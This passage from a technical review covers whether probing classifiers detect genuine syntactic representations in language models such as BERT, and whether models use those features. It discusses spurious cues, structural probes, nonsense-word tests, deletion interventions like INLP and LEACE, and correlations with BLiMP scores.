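With a random split, a probe that always picks the first noun scores about 95% on both training and test data. Like a probe that relies on the ending "-s", it also has high selectivity and a short description length. But it would score zero on a test of only clauses like "the onion that the chef chopped".

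### Using a cue without needing it

One might expect a probe to ignore such cues if the representation contains the true property in a form that is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it may use them anyway. Their result is about linear probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. Logistic regression, a common kind of probe, approaches the same boundary if training goes on long enough and a linear boundary can separate the examples. The theorem has three main conditions:

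- The numbers in the representation fall into two separate groups, one that depends on the property and one that carries the cue.
- The property's own numbers are enough to classify every training example correctly.
- If a probe used only those numbers, the examples nearest to its boundary would be ones that the cue also classifies correctly.

Under these conditions, the probe with the largest margin always gives the cue some weight, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove this by starting with a probe that ignores the cue and adding a small weight for it. The margin grows because the examples nearest the boundary all move further from it, and the others were already far enough away that the small change can't bring them too close.

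Four invented examples show the effect. Let *s* be a number that depends on whether a noun is the subject, and let *c* be positive if the noun comes first and negative if it comes second.

| Training example | *s* | *c* | Distance from boundary, using *s* only | Distance from boundary, using *s* + *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, first noun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Object, second noun | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
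| Subject, second noun | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Object, first noun | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four examples correctly, but the one that weights *s* and *c* equally has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. It will make mistakes on new sentences. For example, a subject with *s* = 1 and *c* = −2 gets a negative total, so the probe labels it an object, even though *s* alone would have given the right answer.

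Half of these training examples contradict the cue, but the probe still relies on it because the contradicting examples are easy and lie far from the boundary. If the training data also contained a subject with *s* = 1 and *c* = −1 and an object with the opposite values, the best weight for *c* would be zero. The effect of counterexamples therefore depends on their difficulty as well as their number.

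Representations in real models do not meet these conditions exactly, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with RoBERTa. In one, the task was to decide whether an MNLI hypothesis contradicts its premise, and the probe had to detect negation words such as "nobody". The researchers first trained a task classifier for which negation was not a useful feature. They then repeatedly trained a linear probe for negation and deleted the direction it used from the representation. The task classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's training data, although it should have been unaffected if the probes had used only features of negation.

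Kumar and colleagues themselves prove that deleting one direction after another eventually destroys any representation, so the collapse alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the classifier did not fall to chance on MNLI when the two labels were uncorrelated. On an artificial dataset, it also collapsed sooner when the correlation was stronger.

They also propose a way to measure how far a probe depends on a cue. It uses only the examples on which cue and property disagree:

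spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy) / (clean probe's accuracy)|

The clean probe is trained on data without the correlation. If it gets 90% of these examples right and the suspect probe gets 45%, the score is 0.5. This test applies the principle behind HANS to probes. Researchers have usually had to construct such examples for syntax.

### Reading a tree from distances

Many of these tests examine the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree, in which links connect each word to the word it depends on. It works as follows:

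1. For every pair of words in the training sentences, count the links between them in the annotated tree. In "The judge called the lawyer", one link separates "judge" from "called" and two separate "judge" from "lawyer".
2. Take the two words' vectors, *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, and compute *d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖², the squared distance between them after multiplying both by a table of weights *B*. Train *B* to bring these distances as close as possible to the counts.
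3. For a new sentence, compute all the distances and join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, called the minimum spanning tree.
4. Calculate the share of the annotated links that this tree contains. This is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which ignores which of two linked words depends on the other and what their relation is.

Linking each word to the next gets three of the four links in "The judge called the lawyer" right, missing only the one between "called" and "lawyer". A probe that had learned only which words are neighbours would therefore score 75% on this sentence.

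The simplified trees also make guessing easier. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) calculate that five words can form only 125 such trees, compared with over a billion if the links have directions and labels.

### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell studied how much probes rely on the meanings of words. A probe might link "drink" to "water" because the two often occur together, without identifying "water" as the object. The researchers trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on sentences in which pseudowords replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "The judge calls the lawyer" might become "The glorp splinks the brund". The grammar stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both. The researchers named the sentences after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense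 poem.

They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two probes. They scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and the perceptron probe, which learns distances that yield the right tree, by UUAS. Every model did worse on the nonsense sentences with both probes. UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, although BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with positions.

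The structural probe's results were weaker. The "majority" baseline used for comparison ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

Word meanings clearly help these probes, but the results are weaker evidence about how well the models represent syntax. A probe trained only on real words may fail to detect structure that is present in the vectors of pseudowords, and the models had not learned these words either. For reasons like these, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the models' syntax. They say that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do so.

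### Swapped subjects and objects

Real words in unexpected roles can also separate meaning from grammar. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained a small neural network as a probe to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2, using 864 nouns of each kind. They trained a second probe on word vectors without context or position, and used its guesses to sort the test nouns. A noun is prototypical if its role matches the guess, as with "chef" as a subject, and non-prototypical otherwise.

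The probe's accuracy on prototypical nouns was high from the input layer onwards, but its accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was low in the early layers and rose gradually through the first half of the network. Most nouns in any text are prototypical, so the average over all nouns was high at every layer. Someone who looked only at this average would conclude that BERT identifies subjects before it has processed any context.

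The researchers then swapped subjects and objects, turning sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so a probe that relies only on the words cannot get both right. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy, so pretrained BERT does represent the difference. However, McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs with the same kind of swap.

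Position could still explain this result, since the subject comes first in both versions. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving each word at most two places. These probes were close to chance on non-prototypical nouns, and the researchers concluded that rough position is not enough. But in "The chef chopped the onion", the nouns are only three places apart, so moves of this size can reverse them. The shuffling therefore damages the "first noun" cue as well as the syntax. A better test would use clauses such as "the onion that the chef chopped", where the object comes first.

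### Models that never saw normal word order

Another way to check a probe is to apply it to a model that cannot have learned much syntax. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. They then fine-tuned it on tasks in normal English, including PAWS, where the model must decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases.

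| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal word order | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled, with some four-word stretches intact | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, but no position information in the model | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| None (random weights) | 65.7% | 56.6% |

Shuffling every word in pretraining lowered the model's MNLI score by only 3.4 points. Its PAWS score suggests that it could still learn about word order during fine-tuning, but MNLI required little of what models normally learn about order in pretraining.

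Sinha and colleagues also report that the shuffled models did well on trained syntactic probes, in some cases almost as well as the normal model. The shuffled models did worse than the normal model on tests of syntax that didn't involve training a probe. The trained probes did not fully show this difference, probably because word identity and knowledge of which words occur together are enough to get many answers right on these tasks.

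This does not apply to every probe. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on the word-by-word shuffled model and got a UUAS of at most 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT. In a 20-word sentence, a random tree contains 10% of the correct links on average, so the probe found essentially nothing. This result is hard to reconcile fully with that of Sinha and colleagues, but they used other probes, some of them non-linear, which may get more out of the words alone. At least for the structural probe, a high score depends on something models learn from normally ordered text, though this could include simple facts about neighbouring words.

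### Passing a syntax test without syntax

Tests that involve no trained probe can make the same mistake. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (Prasad and van Schijndel, 2019) describes a test based on priming, people's tendency to expect a sentence structure again when they have just encountered it. The test trains a language model a little further on sentences of one type and measures how much the surprisal of new sentences falls. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words. If it falls most for sentences of the same type, the model seems to represent that type. The types include sentences with object relative clauses, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", and sentences with subject relative clauses, such as "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers".

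Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, gave the test to two systems that could not use syntax to pass it. One was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three before it. The other was a recurrent network of the original kind, but its extra training used scrambled sentences, from which it could learn only vocabulary. Each showed the expected effect on six of the seven sentence types.

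The n-gram model could succeed because different structures contain different word sequences. For instance, "that the" occurs in "The cake that the baker baked" but not in "The baker that baked the cake". The scrambled sentences worked because sentences of the same type tend to contain similar words. Both effects were smaller than the original one, so the network may have learned some syntax as well. But any significant difference in the right direction counted as a success, whatever its size, and both baselines met that standard.

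### Near and distant words

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) investigated when structural probes fail. They trained the probes on about 12,000 ordinary sentences, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also tested the polar probe, an extension that uses the angle between two words' vectors to recover the direction and type of a link. For each correct link in the test sentences, they recorded whether the probe found it, how many words apart its ends were and how deep in the tree it lay. They also recorded how predictable the words were.

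Accuracy fell as links became longer or deeper, while predictability made little difference. In ordinary text, however, long links also tend to occur in complicated sentences. The researchers therefore generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary to vary one factor at a time:

- Extra adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", put distance between subject and verb without adding another noun.
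- Prepositional phrases, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", put another noun next to the verb.
- Embedded relative clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat chases moves", make the inner subject and verb deeper but leave them side by side.
- Chains such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" add depth while the distance between each subject and its verb stays the same.

When only adverbs separated a subject from its verb, a distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points. Depth had a smaller effect. In sentences with embedded relative clauses, the probes did better on the inner subject and verb than on the outer ones because the inner pair, though deeper, is closer together.

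When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and produced more wrong trees than right ones. These errors were somewhat less common with BERT than with the other two models. HANS includes sentences of this type too, and fine-tuned BERT usually predicted that "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced", connecting the verb to the nearest noun as the probe did.

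Still, the probes do more than link neighbouring words. They were far more accurate overall than a baseline that used only the distance between words. They also did much better than distances between the model's raw vectors, except on the inner subject and verb of embedded clauses and on very deep links. The polar probe made fewer mistakes when the two nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", where only "mouse" agrees with the verb, so it must have had access to some information about agreement.

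Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the bias towards nearby words. Most links in the training sentences connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour such links. The models may also encode syntax in a way that a linear probe distorts, or the models themselves may represent distant links poorly. The controlled sentences cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers used them only to test the probes.

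Vigneaux and colleagues tested how distance affects probes' recovery of 42 grammatical relations from five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did very well on the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was called", but badly on the link between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them". The two relations are about equally common in the data, so frequency does not explain the gap.

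Distance explains part of it. In BERT, doubling the typical distance between two related words lowers the predicted score for the relation by about 17 points if the other factors stay the same. The variety of the heads, the words on which others depend, also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ Σᵧ *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*)

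Here *p*(*x*) is how often the word *x* is the head in a given relation, and *Z*(*x*, *y*) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads give 1 bit if they are unrelated, 0.42 bits if their similarity is 0.5 and 0 bits if they are identical in meaning. Each additional bit lowered the predicted score by about 8 points. This measure and the variation in distances together account for 74% of the variation among relations in BERT and for 61% to 75% in the other models.

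Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of variety as a measure of how limited the models' abstraction is. If a model represented "subject of" as one abstract relation, the choice of verbs should matter little. This reading is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if the representation were abstract and the linear probe read it better for some verbs than for others. The effect of distance is weaker evidence of a shallow cue, because people also find distant relations harder to process.

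### Telling a construction from its look-alikes

The most favourable evidence for probes comes from a test on a rare English pattern. In phrases such as "day to day" and "face to face", the same noun appears on both sides of "to" and the whole phrase has a meaning of its own. "Sticking plastic to plastic" contains the same sequence, but there the first "plastic" is the verb's object and "to plastic" is a prepositional phrase. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) trained a linear probe to tell the two apart using only BERT's vector for "to". No noun occurred in both the training and test data.

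By the fifth layer, the probe's accuracy was over 90%. A classifier that used context-free vectors for the nouns reached about 68%, and accuracy on a control task with random labels stayed near chance. But almost all the test sentences contained the real construction, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the probe rejects look-alikes. A harder version of the task, which also required the probe to identify the construction's meaning, tests this better, and there the probe recognised roughly 80% of the look-alikes.

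Scivetti and Schneider then changed the word order, turning "Go room to room" into "Go to room room", and tested the probe without retraining it. In the first three layers, the probe often still accepted the altered phrase, as one would expect if it relied on the words and not their order. In later layers, it mostly rejected the altered phrases, with the best results at layer 9. Its training data contained no such sentences, so it had not learned to reject them from examples.

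This is good evidence that the later layers encode more than vocabulary. But the correct answer for every altered phrase was "no", so any tendency to answer "no" would raise the score. The probe did label too many phrases as look-alikes in the harder version of the task. It may also have detected that phrases like "room room to" are ungrammatical, as Scivetti and Schneider acknowledge.

### What a failure means for a probe

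BERT's errors on HANS come from BERT itself, but a probe's errors on a controlled set may come from either the model or the probe, which was trained only on ordinary text. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, and Diego-Simón and colleagues, therefore recommend training probes on controlled sentences as well as testing them there. Kumar and colleagues' theorem suggests including sentences in which the cue is wrong and the true property is hard for the probe to detect. If a probe still failed after such training, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't represent the property, though a more flexible probe might succeed.

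*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though publication bias may explain some of this. The success rate also differed little between grammatical phenomena, whereas tests of the models' answers show clear differences, such as better performance on agreement than on negation. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a probe's success does not reliably measure the quality of a model's syntactic representations.

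## Does a model use the linguistic features that probes find?

Even when a probe detects syntax rather than a surface cue, the model may not use that syntax to make its predictions. Suppose an NLI model represents a sentence pair by two numbers, *s* for whether the sentences have the same subject and *o* for the share of words they have in common. If the next layer computes 0 × *s* + 3 × *o*, the model's answer depends only on *o*, so it would fail HANS even though a probe can recover *s* perfectly.

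### Encoding tense without needing it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models on data in which a grammatical property could not help predict the label, then probed the models for that property. For tense, they used a parser to select the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense did not vary between examples. They built two more training sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. The three sets have between 43,000 and 102,000 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on random MNLI samples of the same sizes.

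The models were older than BERT. One added up the vectors of a sentence's words, and the others were recurrent networks. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units. No word that carried the property in a test sentence carried it in a training sentence, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. The table shows the results for the recurrent network that averages its internal states. Guessing would give 50%.

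| Property | Word vectors at the start of NLI training | Probe accuracy, ordinary MNLI sample | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

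Holding a property constant changed the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points across all four models with pretrained word vectors. Much of what the probe found came from those vectors rather than from NLI training, since accuracy dropped sharply when the vectors started out random, though it stayed above 50%.

The selection was imperfect because the parser-based labels agreed with the official ones on only 88% to 89% of the probing sentences, so the "constant" property probably varied a little. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in an artificial task, where the sentences were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, always after the first letter. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it in the trained network's representations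 well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information that the task doesn't require.

A probe can therefore reach 80% accuracy whether or not the model uses tense, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary NLI model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the predictions change.

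### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting a property from BERT's representations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors at one layer. Its weights give one direction in the vector space for each label.
2. Remove each vector's component along these directions. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. If *h* = (2, 5) and *w* = (1, 0), for example, then *h*′ = (0, 5).
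3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a linear classifier does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most frequent label.
4. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors, and check whether this does less harm.

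The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of BERT-base and measured how well BERT could still predict words. In their first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most frequent label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
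|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

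A probe can easily find where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information clearly did harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors destroys nearly everything in them, whichever directions are removed.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and the number of directions removed differed between properties. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, but it applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in pretraining, and deleted phrase boundaries from earlier layers, word prediction worsened most after deletions in layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore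 use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retain them afterwards without using them.

The errors that deletion causes also make sense linguistically. With the words hidden, deleting the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one case, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Knowing that a hidden word is a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, whereas thousands of words are nouns.

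### Changing a property's value

Deleting a property shows that it matters, but not whether the model uses it as the grammar requires. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested this by switching a property to its opposite. In one of its sentences, "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love" and agrees with "the skater". If BERT represented the blank as inside the relative clause, it should lean towards "are", which agrees with "the officers".

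The researchers first used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. To keep other information out of these directions, they trained the classifiers on matched sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", in which the same words occur inside and outside a relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, so their forms did not reveal whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers then changed the vector for the blank at one layer:

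*h*⁺ = *h*_N + 4 Σ |*w*·*h*| *w*

Here *h*_N is what remains of the vector after deletion, and each *w* points towards "inside a relative clause". For example, a component of −1.5 along *w* becomes +6.

Before the intervention, when the two nouns differed in number, BERT-base gave the wrong verb about 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". The intervention raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. It had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changing random directions did not produce this pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected agreement in other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent relative clauses partly as a general category.

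This is strong evidence that BERT uses the feature, because general damage to the vector would not raise errors only where the grammar predicts them. But BERT still favoured the correct verb on average. It may have other ways of finding the subject, or the eight directions may capture only part of the feature.

Probes could detect relative clauses at every layer, but the intervention had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about the layers where it failed, because later layers may transform the changed vector in ways that a linear method cannot account for. They also suggest using the method on HANS, by changing an NLI model's representations so that the person being called resembles the caller. If fine-tuned BERT encodes these roles but doesn't use them, its answers should stay the same after the change.

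### Does deletion take other features with it?

INLP deletes directions found by probes, and Kumar and colleagues proved that probes can rely on correlated features, so the deletion can damage those features as well. Amnesic probing would have led them to conclude wrongly that their MNLI classifier used negation. Stopping the deletion early does not prevent such errors. On an artificial dataset, their classifier initially did not depend on sentence length. By the time its accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 points, because the deletion had mixed length with the features the classifier did use.

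Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. As a second check, they gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its output layer. If deletion had removed only that property, accuracy should recover. It did for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. But they acknowledge that a retrained layer can also learn to make up for the loss of other information.

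*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove at most 45 directions, where INLP removed 240 to 779. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which points from the average of all other vectors to the average of the vectors with that label. LEACE provably removes all information about the property that a linear classifier could use. BERT's word accuracy was 94.1% before deletion. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, with the result of deleting the same number of random directions in brackets.

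| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the original method could not show that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, targeted deletion always did more harm, and accuracy recovered to almost 97% once BERT had the correct labels again. The effect was also much smaller than with INLP. Deleting grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 85, even though it left the probe little better than always choosing the most frequent label.

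These methods avoid needless damage, but they don't fully answer the objection from Kumar and colleagues. If subjects usually come first, a method that prevents every linear classifier from predicting which words are subjects must also remove some information about position, however precise the method is. Carefully matched sentences, like those Ravfogel and colleagues used, address this better because they break the correlation in the data used to find the directions.

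Switching a property's value may also be a better test than deleting it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares leading methods and reports that all of them face a tradeoff between changing the target property completely and leaving other properties intact. Methods that switch the value changed the target property more completely and were more reliable overall than methods that delete it, even when the two were nearly identical in other respects.

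### Do models with better probe scores have better grammar?

Interventions are still fairly rare. Graichen and colleagues found them in only 19% of the studies they reviewed. Another approach is to test, across many models, whether those with higher probe scores also do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.

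Their grammar test was BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, made from templates and covering 13 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in each pair differ only slightly, and only one is acceptable, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

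Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on ordinary sentences. One was the structural probe. The orthogonal probe is a variant of it that rotates and rescales the vectors, and the head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. For each model, they applied the probes to BLiMP's acceptable sentences and fitted a line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × probe score + error

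| Probe | Slope *β*₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model that scores 10 points higher on the probe is likely to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero. Adjusted *R*², the share of the variation between models that the line explains after a correction for chance, is also close to zero.

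Even a significant slope would not have shown that models use the features the probe finds, because a generally better model may score higher on both measures. To check for this, the researchers added a control probe that involves no syntax. It predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. Adding its score to the regression raised the structural probe's *p*-value to 0.214.

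Among the 13 phenomena, the syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, the choice between words like "themselves" and "herself". After correction for testing 13 phenomena, the *p*-value was 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence, since the control probe also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular verb forms (*p* = 0.009). That is a reason for caution, but the control probe did not predict accuracy on anaphor agreement, and both syntax probes remained significant there when the researchers added the control probe to the analysis (*p* = 0.040 and 0.005). Still, a dependency tree has no direct link between a noun like "girls" and "themselves", so it is not obvious why a probe for such trees should predict accuracy on anaphor agreement and not on subject-verb agreement.

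### The link that should matter

A structural probe's score for a whole syntax tree may not show whether the probe found the one link that a pair of sentences depends on. To choose "aggravate" over "aggravates" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model has to connect the verb to "prints". Agarwal and colleagues selected four difficult BLiMP sets, two on subject-verb agreement and two on questions and similar clauses in which the object comes before the verb. For each pair, they recorded whether the probe found the link and whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

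This looks like no relationship at all, but the match rate is a poor measure. If the probe is right on a share *a* of the pairs and the model on a share *b*, and the two are unrelated, they will match on a share

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the probe's and the model's results are unrelated, their expected match rate is 50% when either share is one half, and 82% when both are 90%. A match rate of 50% can therefore mean that the two are unrelated or that one of the tasks is hard. A comparison within each set avoids this problem. The researchers tested whether probe scores were higher on the sentences where the model chose correctly. The scores were significantly higher for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

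### What the missing correlation can show

Agarwal and colleagues' overall result is too weak to support their conclusion that probing does not predict performance on grammar tests at all. The structural probe's slope corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is greater, because many of the models are different sizes of the same family and are not independent.

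The lack of a correlation across models also does not rule out that each model uses the feature, which an intervention could test. Suppose that all 32 models rely on their syntactic representations to choose verbs, and differ on BLiMP mainly because some have seen more of its vocabulary. Probe scores would then not predict which model does best, although deleting the syntactic representations would harm every model. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, saying that they had found no correlation to explain. Their result does show that a probe score is a poor way to rank models by their grammar.

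BLiMP scores don't measure only syntax either. A model can prefer "Many girls insulted themselves" to its ungrammatical counterpart by relying on "many" or the only plural noun, without using the sentence's structure. Graichen and colleagues point out that models match or outperform people on BLiMP's ellipsis pairs, possibly because their errors are easy to spot. They also note that BLiMP includes only what fits into minimal pairs and gives very different cases equal weight.

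Some sets are much harder to pass with a surface cue. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the noun nearest to the verb is "vase", so a model that follows the nearest noun will wrongly choose "aggravates", much as a model that relies on surface heuristics gives wrong answers on HANS. If surface cues in the easier sets were obscuring a relationship with syntax, that relationship should be clearest in sets like this one, but Agarwal and colleagues did not find it there.

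### Debiased models encode more of the bias

The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses also applies to heuristics. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) asked whether methods such as the product of experts remove information about word overlap from BERT's representations, as well as its influence on BERT's answers. They trained a linear probe to predict from BERT's vector for a sentence pair whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They trained a second probe to predict whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, which is the cue behind the subsequence heuristic.

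Compression measures ease of extraction. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model, divided by the description length. When the two labels are equally common, a compression of 4 means that each label takes a quarter of a bit on average. Besides the product of experts, the table includes confidence regularisation, which trains the model to imitate a less confident teacher on biased examples, and debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a bias-only model gets right. All figures are averages over five runs on MNLI.

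| Model | Compression: overlap | HANS, not entailed: overlap | Compression: subsequence | HANS, not entailed: subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | | 1.4 | |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

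Fine-tuning on MNLI made both cues easier to extract, and debiasing made them easier still in all eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on MNLI. A model that does better on HANS therefore still encodes the cue. It may even need the cue, since it has to detect that all the words match before it can treat such pairs differently. Mendelson and Belinkov agree that easier extraction is not necessarily bad.

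They also claim that the more a method improves a model's answers, the easier the bias is to extract. The support for this is mixed. The correlation was positive in six of the seven combinations of bias and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative for negation words on MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant by itself. On SNLI, two debiased models improved on HANS although overlap had become slightly harder to extract. A better test varied only the strength of debiased focal loss, and stronger debiasing made both cues easier to extract.

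Mendelson and Belinkov also probed the models for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense, subject number and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Fine-tuning on MNLI made eight of the nine harder to extract than in pretrained BERT. For swapped words, compression fell from 2.41 to 1.61, not far above the 1.39 for random weights, and debiasing raised it only to 1.67. These figures are for the single vector from which BERT predicts the NLI label, where fine-tuning also made word overlap much easier to extract. The vectors for individual words may retain more information about these properties.

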